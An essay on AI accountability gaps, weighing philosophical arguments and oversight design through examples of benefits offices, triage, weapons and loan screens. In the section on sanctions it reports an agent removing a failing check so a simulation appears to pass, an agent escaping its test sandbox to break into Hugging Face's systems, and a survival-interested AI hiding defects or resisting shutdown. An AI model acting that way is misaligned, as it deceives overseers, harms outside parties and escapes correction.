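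When no operator checks each decision, the system depends on the care of its developers and deployers. In *How AI Developers’ Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions*, Bartsch and Schmidt (2023) asked 132 AI developers how they would design systems in various scenarios. Developers who felt accountable tended to prefer systems that were less autonomous, easier to understand, and able to learn more after deployment.

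The last preference is hard to reconcile with the expectation that accountability prevents responsibility gaps, because Matthias blamed those gaps on machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The developers may have seen learning as a way to correct mistakes. A less autonomous design is also not always a more careful one. A developer who fears blame might add a human approval step that protects her but slows every decision. The survey asked developers what they would do in hypothetical scenarios, so it cannot show that accountable developers build systems that cause less harm.

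Several philosophers have argued that responsibility gaps would make people careless, because the people behind a system have less reason to prevent harm if no one can fairly be blamed for what it does. Sparrow worries that commanders who use autonomous weapons could escape prosecution for war crimes, and Deborah Johnson writes that responsibility helps "keep the pressure on developers" to make their products safe. Königs distinguishes three versions of this incentive argument, in which people lose the fear of blame, of having to pay damages, or of punishment.

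Königs rejects all three because he holds that responsibility gaps can arise only when people have taken reasonable care. A developer who skips her safety tests is still to blame, so it would be fair to make her pay or to punish her. Since she knows this in advance, she has a reason to run the tests. Königs adds that even people who do not deserve blame may sometimes have to pay for the damage they caused, so the second version would be doubtful even if autonomy did excuse careless people.

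This is a good answer to the claim that careless people *ought* to escape penalties. Königs says explicitly that he is discussing the penalties people may justly face, not the ones they actually face. But a developer deciding whether to skip a test will also consider how likely anyone is to find out.

Suppose a firm can spend $50,000 to test whether its benefits program treats different occupations fairly. If it skips the test and someone proves it was careless, it will have to pay $400,000. A firm that cares only about money will run the test if it thinks the chance of such proof is above 12.5%, since 12.5% of $400,000 is $50,000. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the firm will skip the test to save an expected $30,000, even if everyone agrees that it deserves blame.

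Autonomous systems may make carelessness harder to prove. A careful developer and a careless one can both release a system that wrongly refuses 60 delivery riders, so the harm does not show which developer was at fault. The evidence is in each developer's test records, which the developer controls. But investigators can run the program again on the riders' claims, or change one detail at a time to see what caused the refusals. They cannot do that with a caseworker, who may not remember why she refused someone a year ago. If the law requires developers to keep their test records and the exact version of the program, carelessness could be easier to prove than it is in an office where caseworkers decide.

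The incentive argument therefore holds in a more limited form. Königs is right that autonomy does not excuse carelessness, but blame will deter a careless firm only if somebody has the evidence and the power to expose it. A rule that made the firm pay for certain harms whether or not it had been careless would remove the need to prove carelessness.

### Sanctions and the deciding system

The program that makes a firm's decisions does not fear a penalty, even when the firm does. Nathan DeBardeleben argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that this matters because our trust in people depends partly on what they stand to lose. He gives the example of an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening its numerical standards or removing the check that keeps failing,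 which would hide a scientific error. A scientist who did this would know it could damage her career. The agent has no career, and its engineers can only correct or replace it afterwards.

DeBardeleben uses the term accountability asymmetry for cases where the consequences of a bad decision fall on the people and institutions around a system, and not on the part of the system that chose the action. Better predictions do not remove this asymmetry. If developers have rewarded an agent for finishing simulations, it may remove a check even when it predicts that doing so will hide a problem.

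DeBardeleben illustrates the point with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an agent's ability to hack when the agent escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. DeBardeleben disputes that the model went "rogue", because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set. People at OpenAI had chosen the task, made the model less likely to refuse such requests, and relied on barriers that failed. They could be held to account for all of this, but the prospect of consequences for OpenAI did not restrain the agent while it worked.

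One objection is that autopilots and medical devices do not fear punishment either, and we manage them by regulating the organisations that make and use them. DeBardeleben partly agrees, and he does not want to treat the model as a person or take blame away from the deployer. But he replies that a penalty determines who bears the consequences after a failure, so something else has to prevent the harmful action. The organisation must turn its fear of a penalty into limits on what the system can do.

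The asymmetry therefore matters most for agents that can take many untested steps. Before a claims program goes live, an agency can run it on thousands of old cases, and its managers can work through many of their worries. They cannot do the same for every sequence of actions available to an agent with many tools.

DeBardeleben does not measure how much fear of consequences improves human decisions. The experiments with pilots and student recruiters suggest that the effect can be small, at least when researchers impose the accountability. Where the effect is small, an agency that replaces people with a machine loses less than the argument implies. The loss may be greater where people are tempted to do something they know is wrong, as the scientist is. Köbis and colleagues found that language models carried out requests to cheat more often than people did, which is consistent with this, but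 they did not test whether fear of punishment explained the difference.

Giving an AI system something to lose would be a risky solution. DeBardeleben points out that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

### Finding and repairing errors

A good aid can make people worse at finding the errors that remain. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives more detail about the flight simulation in which almost every participant with an aid made an error by following it. Eighty students, half of them with an automated aid, had to respond to 100 events. The aid failed to flag six events and gave wrong instructions about six more.

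On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it gave about 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for those without it. On the other 12 events, they gave about 6 correct responses, compared with 12. Students with the aid therefore gained about 11 correct responses on the first group of events and lost about 6 on the second, for a net gain of about 5. Overreliance cancelled more than half of the benefit, but not all of it.

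If people kept responding the same way, the aid would stop being useful once it mishandled about 20% of events instead of 12%. In practice, they would probably trust it less. The scoring also favoured the students without an aid, because they had no wrong instructions to follow. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it shows how missed errors can cancel a gain, but not that more accountability would have preserved it.

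An agency might use a second AI system to look for the first one's errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that two systems with similar training data or a common underlying model may fail on the same cases. He expresses this with a formula:

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the first system makes an error in a given case, and t is the chance that the checker would miss it. E[b] and E[t] are their averages over all cases. The last term, the covariance, is positive if cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

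The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims come from people with irregular pay. The first system gets 210 of these claims and 90 of the others wrong, for a total of 300 errors. The checker misses 90% of the errors in claims with irregular pay and 10% of the errors in the others. Its average miss rate across all claims is 18%, so a manager might expect it to leave 54 errors. It actually leaves 198, of which 189 affect people with irregular pay.

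Even this flawed checker is much better than nothing, since 198 unrepaired errors is well below the caseworkers' 300. People can share blind spots too. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer an independent check. He also says that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test software all fail together, although studies of pairs of systems suggest that they do.

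Machines can also repair errors without a human. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems had to find and fix software security flaws with no human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. That is about 58% of all the planted flaws, compared with the invented caseworkers' repair rate of 40%. But the organisers knew what flaws they had planted. In a benefits office, someone first has to recognise that a refusal is wrong, which may depend on facts that are not in the file.

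Once someone recognises an error, software is easier to correct across many cases than a group of caseworkers. If one rider wins her appeal and the agency finds the faulty rule, it can correct the rule and reopen the other 59 cases, whereas a supervisor who corrects one caseworker has not corrected her colleagues. A loss of accountability threatens this advantage because it removes the pressure to look beyond the first complaint. If the agency quietly pays the rider who appealed and leaves the rule alone, it fixes only one of the 60 errors.

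### Victims without redress

After an agency repairs a wrong decision, the person affected may still need redress, which makes up for the harm already done. An agency that finally grants a rider her benefit has repaired its error. But if she had to borrow money at high interest to pay her rent, she also needs compensation for that, and probably wants to know why the error happened.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can build up when people cannot contest a computer's output. According to TechTarget's *What is automation bias*, the government began introducing the Horizon accounting system at about 14,000 branches in 1999. Horizon miscalculated some branches' accounts and offered no way to explain the shortfalls it showed. Despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings about the software, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, who ran local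 branches, for theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

The Horizon case shows why a simple count of errors can mislead. A wrongful conviction does far more harm than a small accounting mistake, so a few hundred wrongful convictions could outweigh a large gain in everyday accuracy. The subpostmasters needed someone to investigate the software while they were still only under suspicion, and compensation many years later could not replace that. The case is not evidence that autonomy removes accountability, because Horizon was ordinary accounting software and people decided to prosecute.

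Redress may still be easier to protect than the other goods, since a no-fault scheme can pay victims without identifying a culprit. Compensation can also help an agency find its errors, because claimants who expect to recover their losses have more reason to report a wrong decision. If reports from delivery riders suddenly rose, for example, the agency would know to check its decisions about them. If victims expect no compensation, many will not complain, and the agency's records will understate the system's errors.

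### Refusal by users and the public

People may reject an automated decision because nobody has to answer for it, or because they think the machine is more likely to be wrong. To separate these motives, an experiment would have to tell participants that a system and a human are equally accurate, and vary only whether someone must explain the decision and face consequences for it.

Even then, if an accountable official is more likely to repair errors, a claimant who prefers such an official may simply want a better chance of ending up with the right decision. In the worked example, a claimant has a 3% chance of being left with a wrong decision whether she chooses the caseworkers or the system without repairs. The natural preference for caseworkers in Mainz and colleagues' story is ambiguous in the same way, because a supervisor can reverse a caseworker's decision. An experiment would therefore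 also have to keep the chance of repair equal.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied who had to explain a public decision made with AI and who received the explanation. Citizens considered humans more legitimate than AI systems as "account holders", the ones who demand and judge an explanation. This suggests that people care about who holds an agency to account. But the study doesn't settle whether lost accountability reduces the benefit of an AI system, because it measured legitimacy, and someone can accept a quick payment from an arrangement they consider illegitimate.

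Le and Kunz summarise earlier experiments that suggest other motives for refusal. In a 2019 study by Longoni and colleagues, people resisted automated services because they thought an algorithm would neglect what was unique about them. Lopez and Garza found in 2023 that people considered algorithmic evaluations less fair because they were concerned about transparency. This concern is closer to one about accountability, since people who cannot see the reasons for a decision will struggle to challenge it, but it is not the same as believing that nobody is answerable.

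Adding a human supervisor can help or hurt. Longoni and colleagues found in 2023 that when one algorithm failed, people expected others to fail too, and that human oversight removed this effect. In 2021, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a company's error when an algorithm had made it, but more negatively if a human had supervised the algorithm. A supervisor may make people more willing to use a system and angrier when it fails. People may also expect fewer errors from a supervised system, so these results can't be attributed solely to a wish for someone to be accountable.

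People's views of the humans they already deal with also matter. In a 2024 study by Castelo, participants from countries with high corruption found algorithmic decisions more appealing. Someone who expects an official to demand a bribe and get away with it may not feel that replacing the official with a machine reduces accountability.

Professionals who have to defend their own decisions may be the most likely to combine the two motives. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that accountability makes people examine advice more critically and so notice an algorithm's known error rate more. An accountant might then reject a tool that is right 95% of the time because she imagines having to explain the other 5%. Her doubts about accuracy would come partly from her accountability, and no survey question could neatly separate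 the two.

There is still little evidence that people reject automated decisions specifically because no one is accountable for them. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), varies both trust in an AI forecasting tool and accountability for its errors, but it will run until December 2027. If claimants refuse an agency's system, the agency should ask them why before it appoints someone to take responsibility, because the appointment may not address their reason for refusing.

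## Whether the benefits can justify some loss of accountability

If we judge a system by how many errors go unrepaired, we value accountability only because it leads people to prevent and correct mistakes. By this measure, an AI system is better than the staff it replaced if it leaves fewer people with a wrong decision. But some philosophers think we owe the victim of a serious harm somebody who answers for it, even if this prevents no further harm.

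Suppose the nurses in a hospital's emergency department decide how soon each patient sees a doctor, a task called triage. Every year they make 100 serious errors, such as telling a man with early signs of a heart attack to wait three hours. In 30 of these cases the nurse was careless and deserves blame, and the other 70 are honest mistakes. The hospital then hands triage to an AI system that makes only 60 serious errors a year. The hospital and the developer took every reasonable care, so assume that the system's autonomy leaves nobody to blame for any of the 60, although philosophers dispute whether this can happen.

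### Sparrow's condition for a just war

The best-known argument that better results cannot make up for a gap in accountability comes from military ethics. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks we could not fairly try the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

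Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. He worries that war crimes would otherwise go unpunished, but he also thinks respect for the dead requires it. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know why they died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

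This makes responsibility a requirement rather than a benefit to be weighed against others. An army cannot set it aside by showing that its robots kill fewer civilians, much as a court cannot skip a trial because its guesses about guilt are usually right.

The condition does allow for accidents. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for a death in war, which he considers regrettable but inevitable. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. He makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, since nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who lives and who dies.

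Sparrow's argument is about war and may not apply to hospitals, because an army sets out to kill people and so may owe them more than a hospital owes the patients it is trying to save. Still, a patient's widow might also want to know who decided that her husband could wait. If Sparrow's condition did apply, the hospital would have to switch the system off and accept 40 more serious errors a year.

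Nobody deserves blame for 70 of the nurses' 100 errors, but that need not mean the nurses fail the condition too. A nurse who made an honest mistake can still tell the widow that she made the decision, and explain why. Sparrow thinks this is much of what we owe to relatives, and it does not depend on the nurse being to blame.

### How much a gap matters

Königs thinks an army can fight justly without meeting Sparrow's condition. The three most widely accepted principles for conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means feasible. An autonomous weapon can comply with all three even if nobody is responsible for what it does. If it targets civilians, it violates the first principle whether or not an officer is responsible. Sparrow therefore needs a fourth principle requiring that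 someone be responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow bases this principle on respect for the enemy. Königs replies that a message of respect matters little compared with a life, and that if we had to choose between sending the message and saving one soldier or civilian, we should obviously save the person. An army could also show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. The most powerful way would be to do everything it can to avoid killing civilians, which might require autonomous weapons.

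Königs adds that which acts express disrespect is partly a matter of convention, and that we should change or ignore a convention that hinders better conduct on the battlefield. Sparrow grants part of this in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He accepts that if robots are only the means by which commanders kill, the argument from respect depends on an essentially conventional idea of what respect requires, but he still thinks the argument is strong enough to support a ban.

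Königs is convincing about symbols, but a widow cannot learn from a monument why her husband died. She wants an explanation and someone who will vouch for it. Even if nobody is to blame, the triage hospital could provide much of this by investigating each of the 60 errors, telling the families what went wrong, and having its medical director explain why it uses the system. Königs's reply is weaker if the hospital cannot find out why the system made a patient wait, because the family then has neither an explanation nor anyone to blame.

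Königs says his answer to the argument from respect also applies to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. He would therefore probably approve of the triage system, since 40 fewer serious errors matter far more than any disrespect its use might express.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs cannot admit that responsibility gaps exist and then treat them as unimportant. The word "calamity" implies loss and suffering, so a calamity that bothers nobody makes no sense, whereas a hurricane over an empty sea may trouble no one. Champagne thinks that "responsibility gap" also implies something bad. We praise and blame people in the hope that they will make good choices, so responsibility is good and its absence must be bad. Champagne adds that if Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", Königs could not have said that it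 exists but is not a problem.

However, what we call something does not determine how bad it is. Königs foresaw the objection and wrote that if badness were part of the definition of a responsibility gap, he would say that such gaps do not exist. Champagne would welcome this as a consistent position. But the hospital would still have 60 errors with nobody to blame for them, and it would still have to decide what to do about the system.

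Champagne's claim that we lose something when we cannot assign responsibility is more substantial. It is most plausible when someone has done wrong and gets away with it. In the hospital, the nurses' 30 careless errors a year no longer happen, and it is not obvious that we should miss having someone to blame for them. Even if we should, that loss may be smaller than the gain. Champagne's argument shows that we should not be indifferent to the loss, but it does not show that the hospital should keep the nurses.

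Königs expects engineers to foresee and limit the risks of their machines, but Champagne answers that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine. He compares it to a gun in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction. This comparison exaggerates how unpredictable a triage system would be. Trained systems behave in recognisable patterns, as Champagne accepts, so the hospital can measure how often its system fails.

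Champagne's more useful point is that any pressure on a company has to come before it releases an autonomous machine, because afterwards the company can say it had no part in the machine's particular decisions. He thinks companies will make safety a priority, or limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever harm follows. He does not consider the problem insoluble, so he could let the hospital use its system if someone first agreed to answer for the errors.

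### Tragic choices

Königs argues only that responsibility gaps do little harm, whereas Danaher thinks some do good. Danaher's argument concerns what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, can save only one. She may have a good reason to save the younger, who would probably gain more years of healthy life, and still feel she failed the other.

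Danaher explains this feeling with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he got married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the first belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer both on a beach and at a university, and picks the beach, he may still regret missing the university. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief, because we still feel the obligation we did not meet.

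According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, which is comforting but dishonest. They can make the choice and take responsibility for it, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and often to unfair blame. Or they can pass the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic posts so that other users do not have to.

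Delegating a decision to a machine causes less suffering than delegating it to another person because, as far as anyone knows, today's machines do not suffer. But people get the full benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for the machine's choice. If a hospital blamed a doctor for a machine's choice, it would hand the burden of that choice back to her.

Danaher restricts his argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the moral trade-offs. It would apply if two patients needed the last intensive-care bed. The hospital would then have some reason to let the system choose, even if it chose no better than a doctor. The argument does not apply to the triage system's 60 errors. If the system makes a man with a heart attack wait, it has misjudged the urgency of a case that had a right answer.

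Danaher accepts that a coin toss can do just as well when the claims on both sides are equally strong. But when a health service divides money between many hospitals, the claims differ and someone or something has to weigh them.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a harder objection, that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the outcome. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they let a machine divide it. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even if they would be blameworthy for making it themselves. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field can be right to ask, whatever the arbitrator decides. Danaher also doubts that anyone should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

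That last reply makes the machine less necessary. If the doctor does not deserve blame, the hospital could tell her so and protect her from complaints without using a machine. Danaher could answer that she would feel guilty anyway. But then the machine's advantage is psychological, and experiments would have to measure how large it is. The cadets whom Salatino and colleagues tested felt somewhat less responsible when a computer advised them, but they still made each decision themselves, so their ratings do not show whether a doctor would feel guilty about a choice that a machine made about her own patient.

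Delegation could also make a tragic choice more painful, because programmers may have to state the exact weight of each consideration. A doctor can balance age against urgency without putting numbers on them. Danaher accepts that some systems would expose such trade-offs, but says developers can also build systems that hide them, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage.

Here the doctor's relief leaves the family worse off. If a man did not get the last bed, his children would have no way to check whether the system had counted his disability against him. The hospital could prevent much of this harm by publishing the rule the system follows. The doctor would still not have to choose between two patients in front of her. Somebody would have to write the rule and live with it, but that person would be choosing between kinds of patients, in advance and with time to consult others. Danaher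 himself wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, partly to stop organisations from using machines to hide their role in a decision. He also suggests insurance funds that would compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

### The harm of being responsible for a wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring give a reason to automate that does not depend on dilemmas or feelings. In their benefits-office example, the caseworkers and the AI system are equally accurate, so claimants suffer the same number of wrongful refusals either way. But if the caseworkers decide, some of them will also be responsible for doing wrong, which Munch and colleagues argue is bad for the caseworkers themselves.

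Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, Munch and colleagues argue that being responsible for a wrong can be bad in itself, apart from any punishment, blame or guilt it leads to. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of the two attacked the other, who only defended herself. Even if nobody will ever find out who the attacker was, a parent would hope it was not Anna. They suggest the best explanation is that a life goes worse if it includes serious wrongdoing, whether or not anyone discovers it.

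In another of their examples, Smith and Jones screen job applications and reject Black applicants out of racism. Smith enjoys this, and Jones no longer thinks about it. Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them, since they face no dilemma and feel no distress. Munch and colleagues think automation would benefit Smith and Jones as well as the applicants, because it would stop the two from doing wrong.

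The example of the fight gives the paper's argument less support than it needs. A parent who hopes that Anna behaved well may not think it would have been better if she had never had a choice. The example of the racist recruiters is a more convincing case for automation, but mainly because of what they do to applicants. The benefit to the recruiters' own lives adds little to the case.

Munch and colleagues answer several objections. One comes from retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and might say that we can ignore any harm to them. But even retributivists think wrongdoers deserve only a proportionate amount of suffering. A caseworker who made a bad decision because she had poor information might suffer much more than the little she deserves.

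Another objection is that people's lives also go better when they are responsible for doing right, and automation removes this benefit too. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong may matter more. They compare a recruiter who makes two correct decisions with one who makes three correct decisions and one racist rejection. If each correct decision counts for 10 points and each wrong one for −10, both recruiters score 20, but being the first seems better.

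They add that even if right and wrong decisions mattered equally, the value of doing right might not be enough to make human decisions preferable. Suppose a right decision scores 10 and a wrong one scores −10. People who are right in only four cases out of ten would average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2 per decision. If nobody is responsible for a machine's decisions, those decisions score 0, so the machine comes out ahead.

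Most competent staff do much better than four out of ten. Caseworkers who are right 95% of the time would average 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9 points per decision, which automation would remove. Automation would score higher only if being responsible for a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad as being responsible for a correct one is good. Honest mistakes weaken the argument for automation further, because a careful caseworker who gets a case wrong may not be responsible for any wrongdoing.

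Munch and colleagues also consider the charge of paternalism. Doctors would rightly object if a hospital replaced them for their own good, since many find meaning in difficult and important work. They reply that this objection might outweigh the reason to automate but does not remove it. If a hospital has already decided to use a machine because it is faster and more accurate, having fewer people do wrong is an additional benefit.

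Something like this argument applies to triage, where the system spares some nurses from having a careless and perhaps fatal decision on their conscience but also takes away thousands of good decisions they could be proud of. The 40 patients are a much stronger reason to use it than the nurses' interests, which could decide the matter only if the two options were otherwise about equal. Even in the benefits office, the options are equal only in accuracy, because claimants would lose the chance to question a caseworker.

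### Comparing machines with the people they replace

Whether a machine reduces accountability depends on how much accountability there was before. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers.

That existing gap is wide because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or sometimes recklessness. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he mistakes them for Taliban fighters. Their commanders also escape liability, since a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a crime only if a subordinate committed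 one. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone.

Heller also thinks that critics overstate the accountability gap that machines create. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills police officers because it confuses their uniforms with military ones. The officer who launched it may not have known this could happen, but a programmer who knew about the weakness could be guilty of a crime. An operator who kept using a weapon after it had behaved unpredictably could not easily plead ignorance either.

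The triage system passes this test because it makes 60 errors a year for which nobody deserves blame, while the nurses made 70. But the share of errors with nobody to blame has risen from 70% to 100%. Heller asks about the number of such errors, specifically whether machines will make them more often than people do. Sparrow, who objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, seems to care about the share.

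For the hospital, the number of errors without anyone to blame is a better guide than their share. If the nurses made another 30 careless errors a year, the share would fall to about 54%, although more patients would be harmed. In war, the number also depends on how often armies attack. If soldiers make a blameless mistake in one attack out of 20, they make 50 such mistakes in 1,000 attacks. A machine that errs in only one attack out of 50 would make 80 if its speed led the army to carry out 4,000 attacks.

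Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees with Heller that a gap already exists, but denies that we have to accept it. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears within an ordinary air strike. When civilians die, everyone involved can think someone else was at fault. The analyst who estimated casualties may feel the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, and the commander may believe he acted on good information. Bo suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures of the whole process, and AI adds further layers to that process. She wants criminal law to adapt, and expects it to focus more on the risks people knew about and on failures to supervise.

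Bo also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors. Most armies plan to use AI together with people rather than in place of them. She cites a report in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people as targets. One source said that staff often spent only about 20 seconds checking that a target was male before they authorised a bombing. If the strike killed the wrong man, it would be hard to say whether the error was the machine's or the staff's. Bo adds that there may be no statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's.

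Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the lack of statistics is a legitimate concern, but he points to psychological studies of decisions under stress and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. He argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat must prove that the weapon would comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. He sees no moral argument against using them if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

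Heller's reply does not directly address Bo's view that the law should narrow the existing gap. The two positions are compatible on this point, because a weapon could be good enough to use even if the law did too little about the deaths it caused. Bo's doubts about measurement challenge Heller's position more directly, since a state that cannot show how often its soldiers err cannot meet the burden Heller places on it.

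A hospital is better able to make the comparison because, before installing the system, it can look up what happened to patients whom the nurses told to wait and run the system on the same records. But Bo's first point still applies. Some of the nurses' 70 honest mistakes may have happened because managers gave each nurse too many patients. If so, the managers deserve some of the blame, and hiring more nurses might have prevented as many errors as the system does. The hospital should therefore compare the system with a properly staffed department as well as its current one.

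## Designing human oversight that carries real responsibility

A hospital that wants someone to answer for each triage decision could have a nurse confirm whatever its AI system recommends. Holding her responsible would be fair only if she could have noticed a mistake and stopped it. Whether she could depends largely on choices other people make, such as what her screen shows, how many patients she must handle, and what happens when she disagrees.

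A bank makes similar choices when it designs a loan-approval screen. Suppose a program scores each application, and a loan officer has to approve its recommendation before it takes effect. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the amount, a score out of 100 and the word "refuse", above a large "Confirm" button. A smaller "Disagree" button opens a form where she must justify her decision to her manager. The same program then scores the case again, and the bank follows the new score. She has four minutes for each application, and her bonus depends on how many she completes.

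One applicant is a taxi driver whose income halved last year because he spent months in hospital. He has recovered and earns as much as before. The program recommends refusal because his income fell. A letter from the hospital is in his file, three clicks away, but the officer presses "Confirm" without opening it.

### What the loan officer needs

The loan officer meets none of the four conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues are necessary and sufficient for a person to oversee a system effectively.

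| Condition | What it requires | Where the loan screen fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The same program decides every case she disputes |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what her options would do | She sees a score without reasons, and the letter is three clicks away |
| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | Her attention drifts after dozens of similar cases |
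| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce | Her bonus rewards speed, and disagreeing costs her time |

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An officer who has real power, good information and a clear head, but refuses taxi drivers out of prejudice, is fully responsible but ineffective as a safeguard. The officer at this bank is not responsible for the refusal, because pressing her "Disagree" button would have changed nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such options pseudo-options. She might still deserve some blame for never telling anyone that the button does not work.

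The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a university's admissions tool may only need to be able to overrule it and report problems to the supplier. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a bank set a low standard and call its officers effective overseers.

The definition also covers only the moment of decision. An officer who has hardly slept may lack self-control at her desk. If she stayed up playing games, we could still trace any resulting mistake to that choice, as we do with a drunk driver. If the bank gave her two shifts in a row, the mistake traces back to the bank.

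Better working conditions can help meet several of these requirements at once. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy. This can make overseers more likely to want to do the job well, although it cannot stop someone with bad intentions from taking it. The bank could start by dropping the bonus for speed.

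### Control over the whole system

An organisation can also ask whether its people control the system as a whole. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system.

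One can test for tracking by changing a fact and seeing whether the decision changes when it should. The bank refuses people because they are unlikely to repay. If the driver had lost his licence, his income would probably have stayed low and a refusal would have made sense. He was ill and has recovered, but the program still refuses him. It responds to the fall in his income but not to whether the fall is likely to last, which is what matters to the bank.

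The bank also fails the tracing condition, because none of the people who contributed to the refusal understands enough to answer for it. The supplier's engineers know how the program calculates a score but not how the bank uses it. The credit manager who bought the program knows what the bank owes its customers but not what raises or lowers a score. The officer knows neither what affects a score nor what the bank owes its customers.

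A better screen could help with tracking, because the officer could respond to the hospital letter that the program ignores. But the bank could also meet both conditions without her. It could add a question to the program about why an applicant's income fell, and have a credit manager learn how the program works and take charge of it. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with an autonomous decision system, and putting a person in the loop does not guarantee it.

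The tracking condition is less clear about whose reasons should count. Suppose the bank's managers care only about profit and find that people who were recently ill default slightly more often. A program that refused all of them loans would fully reflect the managers' actual reasons. It would fail the condition only if the relevant reasons were the ones the managers *ought* to have. That reading protects applicants better, but designers cannot apply it just by asking managers what they want.

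The driver has little role in either account. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. It also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. The driver knows better than anyone why his income fell, so one extra question about it on the application form might help him more than any improvement to the officer's screen.

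### When to ask for approval and how long to allow

A person who has to approve each action beforehand can prevent irreversible harm, but this causes delay and, when requests keep coming, inattention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A veto causes no delay when the system is right, but the person has to notice a mistake in time. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure can remove causal power as well as knowledge, because the chance to override the system can pass before the person is able to act.

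The bank could combine approval beforehand with review afterwards. The officer could approve loans before the money goes out, because it is hard to recover later. The bank could send refusals at once and let her reopen them within a week. This would be faster, but during that week an applicant could lose the house they wanted to buy.

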